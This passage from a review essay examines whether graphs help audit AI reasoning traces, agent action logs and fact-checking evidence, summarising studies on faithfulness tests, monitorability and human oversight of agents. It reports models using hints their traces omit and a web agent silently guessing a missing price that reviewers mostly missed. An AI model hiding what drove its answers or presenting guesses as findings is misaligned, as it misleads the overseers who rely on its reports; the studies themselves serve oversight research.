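| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The stronger models connected ready-made steps almost perfectly but made more mistakes when they had to supply the steps themselves. Questions that needed more steps were harder. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 78% of the links for two-step questions and 34% for four-step questions. Some of these apparent errors may be valid alternatives, because a question can often be broken down in more than one way.

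Liu and colleagues find mistakes by looking for the first wrong node, which has a wrong answer even though every answer it depends on is right. They prompt Llama-3.1-70B with each sub-question ten times for each combination of earlier answers that has come up, then use the answer frequencies to calculate a confidence score for each node. Among questions with a wrong final answer, the node with the lowest score was the first wrong one 70% of the time.

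The program used the correct graph from the benchmark, so the result would probably be lower with a graph that a model built. About half of the MuSiQue questions need only two steps, which makes a lucky guess fairly likely.

The three methods differ in how the researchers tested the graph and in what they say it represents:

| Study | Test of the graph | What the graph represents |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Agreement between annotators | The structure of the text as a person would read it |
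| Huang and colleagues | Accuracy of audits that use it | The logical relations between parts of the trace |
| Liu and colleagues | Match with the benchmark's graph | An output of the model, not its hidden reasoning |

### Why a correct graph can miss the cause

A graph of the text can be accurate even when the trace is unfaithful. In the Arden trace, the model might have read "22%" in the newspaper and then written a calculation that gives that figure. An accurate graph of the text would still show the answer coming from the calculation.

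Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measure of influence inside the model, taken from an earlier method called Thought Anchors. This method blocks the model's access to one step while the model processes a later one, and measures how much the probabilities of the later words change. If the written links match the internal ones, influence should be strongest between linked steps. For QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, the measure predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the steps just before it.

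The mismatch doesn't prove that the text is unfaithful, because distance between steps adds noise to the measure, and blocking one step may have little effect if another repeats it. But the written links don't reliably show what happened inside the model.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to the questions they gave models. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in the trace. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows that a trace can leave out a cause of the answer entirely, and a graph of that trace can't include it.

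More recent work studies monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from the available information. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) cites *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) as showing that an observer's judgments depend on which parts of a run are visible. A trace can help with this even if it does not fully explain the cause of the behaviour. For example, the doubts that Lee and colleagues found in traces help predict errors whether or not those doubts influenced the answer.

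### Changing a step to see what happens

An intervention on the trace is a more direct test of faithfulness. The tester changes one step, has the model continue from there, and compares the new answer with the original. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, describes this using a causal model in which each step depends on the question and all the earlier steps:

sᵢ = f(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) + noise

a = g(q, s₁, …, sₙ)

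Here q is the question, sᵢ is a step and a is the answer. A second model writes a contradictory version of one step, by reversing a fact or negating a premise, for instance. The first model then writes new versions of the later steps and a new answer, a*. The faithfulness score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where S is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the answer hardly changed. Khanzadeh counts a case as a violation if the similarity is above a set threshold and the change to the step was substantial.

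The experiment used GPT-4o, changed only the first step of each trace, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the similarity of the answers:

| Questions | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, yet the final answer barely changed (similarity 0.97). The mathematical answers changed more, which makes sense if the model has to calculate them instead of remembering them.

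The size of the experiment is unclear. Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 questions but later refers to an audit of 30 traces, with violations in 76.7% of them. The percentages in the table can't all come from those 30, since they would require at least 40 traces. Khanzadeh also reports no control in which the model continued from an unchanged step, so some of the changes in the answers could be random variation.

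### What an unchanged answer proves

Khanzadeh concludes that the traces with unchanged answers mostly did not produce those answers. But the paper reports that the model often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. In those cases, the later steps may well have produced the answer.

Suppose a model has read a notice about Arden's current limit and writes, "The city raised the limit from 30 to 40 km/h on 1 September 2025. It is now December. The limit is 40 km/h." A tester changes the first sentence to "The city kept the limit at 30 km/h in September 2025." The model could continue in several ways:

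| Next step | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "It is now December, so that limit still applies." | 30 km/h | The changed step influenced the answer. |
| "But the notice gives a limit of 40 km/h from 1 September." | 40 km/h | The model repaired the step and may have used the repair. |
| "It is now December." | 40 km/h | The answer came by another route, such as the notice or the model's memory. |

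φ would be the same for the last two rows, so a tester also has to read the new steps. To prevent a repair, the tester could require an answer immediately after the changed step. To close off other routes, the tester could also remove the notice or invent a city that the model can't remember. Khanzadeh suggests changing several steps at once in future work, which would help when a trace states the same fact more than once.

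The answer may also stay the same because there were two grounds for it, each sufficient alone, such as the notice and the model's memory. The same can happen when a tester removes a document.

A changed answer is stronger evidence if answers change more often than in a control. It shows that the model responded to the new text, but not that the original trace included everything that affected the answer. A model that passes this test could still use a hint that its trace leaves out.

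The same kind of test works on a graph supplied to the model. Liu and colleagues came close to this test by replacing the correct edges for 446 questions with imperfect ones from Llama-3.1-70B. When the graph was simply included in the prompt, the F1 score of the final answers fell only from 0.622 to 0.620. When a program used the edges to decide which answers to pass to each sub-question, the score fell from 0.657 to 0.599.

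The small change in the first case suggests that the model made little use of the edges, although gains and losses on individual questions may have cancelled out. In the second case, the edges were certain to matter because the program had to follow them. This design guarantees part of the system's faithfulness, but the model could still answer each sub-question from memory.

### From recorded actions to a graph

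An agent's actions leave records that don't depend on its own account of them. If an agent claims to have run a test, for example, a log can show whether it did and what the result was. Kim and colleagues' system, LEDGER, builds a graph from such records in three layers:

| Layer | Contents | How LEDGER builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, commands, results and other events, with links to the original transcript | Ordinary code parses the transcript. |
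| Evidence nodes | Units of work, such as a command with its output, and objects such as files or plots | A language model interprets the trace records. |
| Workflow nodes | Phases of the task: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim | A language model groups the evidence nodes. |

LEDGER runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It saves a notification when a session starts, when the user sends a request, before and after the agent uses a tool, and when the agent stops. These notifications can miss actions, so LEDGER also keeps an unaltered copy of the transcript. It marks entries it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.

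The language model then adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In Arden, an agent might open the city's injury data, run a script, save a table and report a 22% fall. A reviewer could follow the links from that claim back to the table, script and data, and open each one.

The links deserve less trust than the records. The transcript can establish that the agent ran a test, but the model decides whether that test supports the claim. If the test checked only that the data file opened, a "checked by" link to the 22% figure would be misleading even though both records were genuine. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred parts can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so LEDGER keeps the original records and logs of how it built the graph available.

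Recorded scripts also allow a cleaner intervention than reasoning traces do. A reviewer could change the later average in the Arden data from 14 to 16 and run the script again. If the script calculates the fall from the data, the result should change from 22% to 11%. An ordinary script can't restore the expected answer unless someone has written it into the code. This tests how the script produced the figure but doesn't explain why the agent chose that analysis.

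### LEDGER's two case studies

In the first case study, an agent using GPT-5.5 cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script failed because an optional piece of software was missing. LEDGER linked the failure to the later repairs, the successful run and the checks of the output. A reviewer could also trace the reported pattern through the plot and tables to the source data, and see how many readings were missing.

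The second agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The function had to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again.

The finished code shows only one function, and the agent's final message reports one passing run. LEDGER's graph separates the original design from the later repair and shows which test covered which part, so a reviewer can see how much the passing tests support the agent's claim that the work is complete.

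These examples show that the graph can make useful details easier to find, but Kim and colleagues report no trial with reviewers. They did not measure whether people found more errors with LEDGER than with the ordinary transcript, or how often its links were wrong. They also leave for future work whether LEDGER would build the same graph twice from the same session.

### Do graphs help reviewers?

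The most favourable evidence comes from students checking mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students to one of four displays and analysed results from 125 of them. Each student judged ten solutions to school-level problems and tried to find the wrong step in any they rejected.

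| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text, but their verdict scores did not differ significantly from one another. The displays also added a problem summary and colour-coding, so the benefit may have come from these features more than from the graph itself. Speed did not differ significantly between individual displays. Zhou and colleagues give identical test statistics for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which suggests a reporting error.

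Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have been right 90% of the time, more than the average for any display. The students' success in identifying the wrong step is better evidence that the displays helped, since rejecting every solution would not have identified that step. In real work, a careless auditor who approves everything may look competent, since Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of the steps in model reasoning are correct. They suggest planting known errors to catch such auditors.

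Results were less encouraging for a graph of an agent's actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 participants each, using an agent that browses the web. In one task of the first study, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

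The second study compared a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with clickable evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

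Each display had different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that flowcharts can mislead people. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price. Some participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a sequence of completed actions doesn't show.

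In the third study, participants used a new display based on the list of requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but its size is uncertain because the study had few participants.

The kind of error may explain why the graph seemed to help in one setting but not the other. The mathematics students could see every number and find the mistake on the screen, while the people checking the web agent often had to notice a missing search or an unstated assumption. A graph of Arden's figures would probably help someone find a wrong subtraction, but it wouldn't reveal the bypass unless someone had recorded it or the display prompted the reviewer to look for other causes.

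Many evaluations of these displays don't measure how well people find errors. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people could find information in an agent's records. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) used case studies and interviews with 16 people to assess a graph for finding reasoning errors. *Vis-CoT* (2025) reports more accurate final answers when users could delete wrong steps from a graph and add their own, but those gains partly reflect what the users already knew about the subject.

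Reviewers also don't always look closely. In interviews reported in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers described their oversight as mostly spot checks and rules of thumb. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could pass whether or not the defects were there, instead of looking for evidence that would expose them.

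## Whether graphs improve on the same evidence as text

The trial with mathematics students couldn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the display's other features. Tests of automatic checkers have the same weakness. A checker that uses a graph usually differs in other ways from the text-based checker it is compared with, and any of those differences could explain a higher score.

To measure the effect of structure alone, a researcher has to test the same model with and without the graph, keeping the evidence and budget the same. For the Arden claims, both tests would include the city report, the newspaper article, the university study and the dates of each limit as ordinary text. One test would add the graph's edges, showing which documents support or oppose the injury claim and which one repeats another.

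### What can look like a benefit of structure

| What else may differ | Arden example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Only the graph version finds the university study. | Give both versions the same documents. |
| Information | Only the graph version has the dates. | Write the dates beside the text. |
| Computation | The graph version calls the model five times and the text version once. | Allow both the same number of calls. |
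| Trained parameters | The graph version has an extra component trained on similar questions. | Train the same component with graphs from other questions. |
| Chance | The same model gives a different verdict on a second run. | Run each version several times. |

A graph that finds evidence a text search misses is useful, but a better text search might find it too. For instance, repeated text searches might have achieved much of the multi-hop gain in *Grounded Continuation*.

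### Putting the graph inside the model

In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) apply most of these controls to a design from their own company, SeKondBrain AI Labs. Many of the results are unfavorable to the design, which makes the study more credible than a typical company evaluation.

The design feeds a graph of concepts directly into a language model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each word draws on every other word. The first of its two mechanisms adds a bonus when the graph links the concepts behind two words:

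attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B)

The first term contains the model's ordinary scores for each pair of words, and B contains the bonuses. The softmax function turns the totals into shares that add up to 1.

The test used 200 questions that require several facts, from MuSiQue and a similar set called HotpotQA. The model, flan-t5-small, has only 77 million parameters and received the same passages with the mechanism on and off. With the mechanism on, pairs of words linked to relevant concepts received 2.758 times as much attention as pairs linked to irrelevant ones, compared with 2.759 times as much with it off. The model already gave more attention to the relevant words without the mechanism, partly because they tend to be close together.

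The bonuses averaged 0.002, while the ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 4.3. No answer changed, although each took 16% longer to produce. Multiplying the bonuses by 1,000 changed 122 of the 200 answers and lowered F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.188 to 0.157. A revised version that took the question into account raised F1 to 0.197, but so did a control with shuffled relevance scores.

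The second mechanism lets the model use a list of concepts from the graph alongside the text. In an early version, a rescaling step unrelated to the graph reduced F1 to 0.006. After Duggal and colleagues repaired it and trained the component for three rounds, F1 rose to 0.221. When they trained the same component with concepts from other questions, F1 still reached 0.213. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra trainable parameters, and the remaining 0.008 was not statistically significant. A better relevance score widened the gap to 0.010, but this came from eight questions and disappeared when they repeated the test with a model of 250 million parameters.

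Writing the graph's paths out as text didn't help either. F1 was 0.178 with the paths added and 0.188 with the passages alone, although the paths may have left less room for the passages within the fixed input limit. Larger models might make better use of a graph, but the researchers could reach those only through a remote service, so they couldn't modify the attention mechanism.

### Dates and status labels

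Dates helped much more. Duggal and colleagues used 211 LongMemEval questions, about facts that had changed or the timing of events. All versions started from the same four messages for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No dates | Dates beside the text | Newest session only | Versions resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flan-t5-large | 25.1 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
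| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.2 | 59.2 | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8 | 65.9 | 44.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 122B | 40.8 | 61.1 | 40.8 | 59.7 |

Adding dates to the text raised accuracy by 13 to 25 points. Keeping only the newest session helped the three large models little or not at all. Favouring recent passages similarly failed in the Chronofy tests.

The last column shows results for a simple form of temporal graph. A program groups messages that seem to be about the same thing, labels the latest as current and marks earlier ones as superseded. The scores were always within two points of those for dated text, and none of these differences was significant. However, one model, Qwen2.5-72B, gained 5.1 points on questions about changed facts. gpt-oss-120b graded the answers, including its own, but a simpler check for the correct words gave similar overall results.

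The program's weak point was how it grouped messages. On questions about changed facts, it marked the latest message containing the answer as current only 23% of the time. It compared whole messages by meaning, so it might not connect "You can only do 30 in the centre" with "The council has put the limit up to 40". A graph that stores both as values of Arden's speed limit would connect them, provided a program had extracted the values correctly. The experiment shows that dates can be useful without a graph, but it doesn't rule out that a better graph would help.

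The other experiment with large models gave a much bigger effect. Duggal and colleagues invented 500 cases in which news outlets reported claims about fictional companies. Some outlets had the same owner, which only a separate register revealed. A claim counted as established if outlets from two different publishers reported it, and each model received this rule in its instructions. The researchers then presented the cases in three ways:

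- the original reports and the ownership register;
- a list of claims with their sources;
- a list of claims with a status that a program had worked out from the rule, after removing retracted claims.

An unsupported assertion meant presenting an unconfirmed claim as fact, relying on a retracted one, or preferring an unconfirmed claim to an established one. The table gives its frequency in the cases where it could occur:

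| Model | Reports | Claims and sources | Claims with status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.0% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.0% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 122B | 53.7% | 67.0% | 5.0% |

All three models did worse with the list of claims without a status than with the ordinary reports, and with the list they relied on retracted claims almost every time. Organising the evidence was therefore not enough. The models improved when a program applied the rule and gave them the result.

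The experiment didn't include the same labels beside the original reports, so the graph may not have been necessary. The test also favoured the labels, because the same rule determined both the labels and the correct answers, and the register was complete. In Arden, a label such as "one independent source" could stop a model from counting the newspaper and the city report separately, but only after someone had discovered the copying. Even with the labels, gpt-oss-120b often answered "unknown" when it should have reported a claim as unconfirmed, so its overall accuracy was 86.4%.

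### Finding evidence and judging it

A graph that improves retrieval will help only if missing evidence causes the errors. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, test this by dividing a check into four operations:

1. Retrieval returns candidate passages.
2. Search control decides whether to search again and what to look for.
3. Selection chooses up to eight passages.
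4. A language model judges the claim from those passages, and fixed validation rules then accept its verdict or change it to "not enough information".

Human annotators had already marked the evidence for each claim, so the researchers could see at which step it was lost. If the marked evidence was not among the candidates, retrieval had missed it. If it reached the judge and the verdict was still wrong, the researchers compared the judge's original verdict with the verdict after validation.

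The experiments used 293 claims and mostly ran Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model. In the first setting, the collections contained only evidence that the annotators had used. The graph-assisted method started with 40 passages found by similarity in meaning, followed up to two links between entities, and added up to 30 more passages. A ranking program then chose which passages the judge would read. For all 293 claims, these were the same passages as without the graph.

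This result was almost inevitable. The two Wikipedia collections held only 46 and 52 passages, so 40 candidates covered most of each one. The third set consisted of real-life claims, each with its own collection of at most ten items. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't build a graph of the full collections, which included 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, so they couldn't test a graph where evidence was hard to find.

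A single search that combined keywords and meaning retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. Yet the system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when it should have labelled them supported or contradicted, and the judge had received complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33, and the validation rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

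One claim was that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions to the country. The judge model correctly rejected it in its reasoning but gave the verdict "supported". A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Better retrieval could not have corrected the judge's error. The choice of judge also made a large difference. When ten judge models read identical passages, their accuracy on the real-life claims ranged from 48% to 72%.

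With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the judge still received complete evidence for 109 of 128 claims. The loss came mainly from the 65 claims that the evidence couldn't settle. The system handled 49 of them correctly with the small collections but only 14 with the full ones, because the judge usually chose a definite verdict once it had pages on the same subject.

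More elaborate searches used two to nine times as many model calls without a clear gain. One planned up to four questions, each of which could depend on an earlier answer, like the graphs of sub-questions that Liu and colleagues tested. It lost between 14 and 23 points, partly because an invalid reply at any step counted as a failure. The judge changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims when it received identical requests in a second run, so Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat a difference of up to four points as evidence that one method is better. They had also used these claims while developing the system, so the results may not carry over to new ones.

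Controlled comparisons have found that ordinary retrieval matched or beat graph methods on questions about details or a single fact, while graphs helped more as questions required more steps. Results on multi-step questions vary, however. In the test by Duggal and colleagues, adding graph search found a needed passage that text search had missed for only 6 of 200 questions, and added at least one irrelevant passage for 170. F1 rose from 0.164 to 0.188 even though the share of needed passages fell slightly, so better evidence can't explain the gain. Their graph linked concepts that appeared together or had similar meanings, which probably created many weak links.

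### Two studies where graphs did better

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MEVER*, report better retrieval with a graph that connects each evidence text to its images. The system uses one encoder for text and another for images, which convert them into lists of numbers. At each of 12 steps, the encoders exchange information along the graph's edges. The table shows the percentage of correct evidence found in the top three results, on two sets of claims about charts and two of other claims:

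| Test set | Baseline with the same kinds of encoder | MEVER without images | MEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIChartClaim | 68.1 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| ChartCheck | 64.8 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| Mocheg | 38.1 | 37.3 | 40.1 |
| MR2 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 13.1 |

This baseline comes fairly close to a matched comparison. Extra parameters probably don't explain MEVER's lead, because the parts that connect the encoders add less than 1% to their size. But on AIChartClaim, MEVER beat the baseline by 6.6 points even without images, so links between texts and images can't explain most of its lead there. Training MEVER with images from other texts would show whether the correct links matter.

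Zhang and colleagues also gave every system the evidence that MEVER had retrieved and compared the verdicts. MEVER led the best alternative by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Using the same evidence removes the effect of retrieval, but the systems still differ in size, training and how they combine evidence, so the lead can't be attributed to the graph. MEVER's graph also has no edges for opposition, valid time or assumptions, so the results are not evidence about graphs that have them.

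Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, compare the source with the answer more directly. Their program, CalamrFlow, works as follows:

1. It turns each text into a graph of concepts and the roles that connect them, such as who did what.
2. It links similar concepts across the two graphs and calculates how much could flow through each link, with more similar concepts allowing more flow.
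3. A graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbours, classifies the answer as supported or unsupported.

Representing evidence as a graph could in principle help distinguish sentences that contain nearly the same words in a different order. For example, 30 is the old limit in "Arden raised the limit from 30 to 40" but the new limit in "Arden lowered the limit from 40 to 30".

CalamrFlow was right 94.9% of the time on HaluEval, a test of detecting unsupported answers, compared with 76.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On MedHallu, a medical test, its F1 was 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for GPT-4o. But Landes and colleagues trained CalamrFlow on 70% of each dataset and took the other models' scores from earlier papers. They didn't train a text classifier on the same examples. That comparison is essential because a trained classifier can learn patterns in the wording, as BERT did on FactKG.

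One of the reported wins, CalamrFlow's on HDM-Bench, is no better than always giving the same answer. CalamrFlow had an F1 of 85.0%, compared with 73.6% for the best alternative, but a program that always answered "unsupported" would score about 86%, since 76% of the answers in that test were unsupported. CalamrFlow's AUROC was 0.534, barely better than guessing.

Removing links from the finished graphs lowered CalamrFlow's scores, and moving them had a smaller effect. This shows that the classifier used the links, but not that they were better than text, since a classifier trained on complete graphs may do badly on damaged ones simply because they are unfamiliar. In a second test, which rebuilt the graphs with links missing or moved, the scores rose and fell without a clear pattern.

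### What a graph costs

The studies measure different costs on different machines, so their figures can't be ranked. They do show where each method does its work:

| Method | Building | Updating | Checking one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated text | Index the passages. | Add the new passage and its date. | One search and about one model call |
| Multi-step search | Index the passages. | Add the new passage. | Two to nine times as many model calls |
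| Concept graph | Extract concepts and links from every passage. | Match new mentions to stored concepts and revise nearby links. | Follow links, then call the model |
| CalamrFlow | Train for about a day per run on each dataset. | Convert new source texts into graphs. | Align two graphs, with no call to a language model |
| MEVER | Train for about 1.5 hours on four GPUs for the largest dataset. | Encode new texts and images. | Search, then run the trained model |
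| Dependency records | Have a model interpret each statement. | Interpret new statements and revisions. | Follow links, usually in a tiny fraction of a second |

The model-call counts reported by Pavlíček and colleagues exclude indexing and ranking, so even the text method takes more computation than the table shows. Following links takes little computation in a small graph, but the amount can grow quickly. If each node has 10 links, two steps can reach about 100 nodes and three steps about 1,000. Finding the value for a particular date is much easier, because a program can search an ordered list of versions without reading them all.

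Whether a graph saves money depends mainly on how often people use it. Let B be the cost of building it, U the cost of one update, m the number of updates and n the number of checks. If a check costs t from text and g from the graph, the graph is cheaper when

n × (t − g) > B + m × U

In the RECON test, following stored links cost about $0.13 less per query than giving GPT-4o the full outline. If building the records cost $13 and nobody updated them, the savings would cover the $13 after about 100 queries.

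For a single question about Arden's speed limit, reading the city's notice would take less work than building a temporal knowledge graph. For a navigation service that answers the question thousands of times, a dated entry would soon save more work than it took to create. The service would also have to keep the entry up to date, since one missed change would make all those answers wrong.
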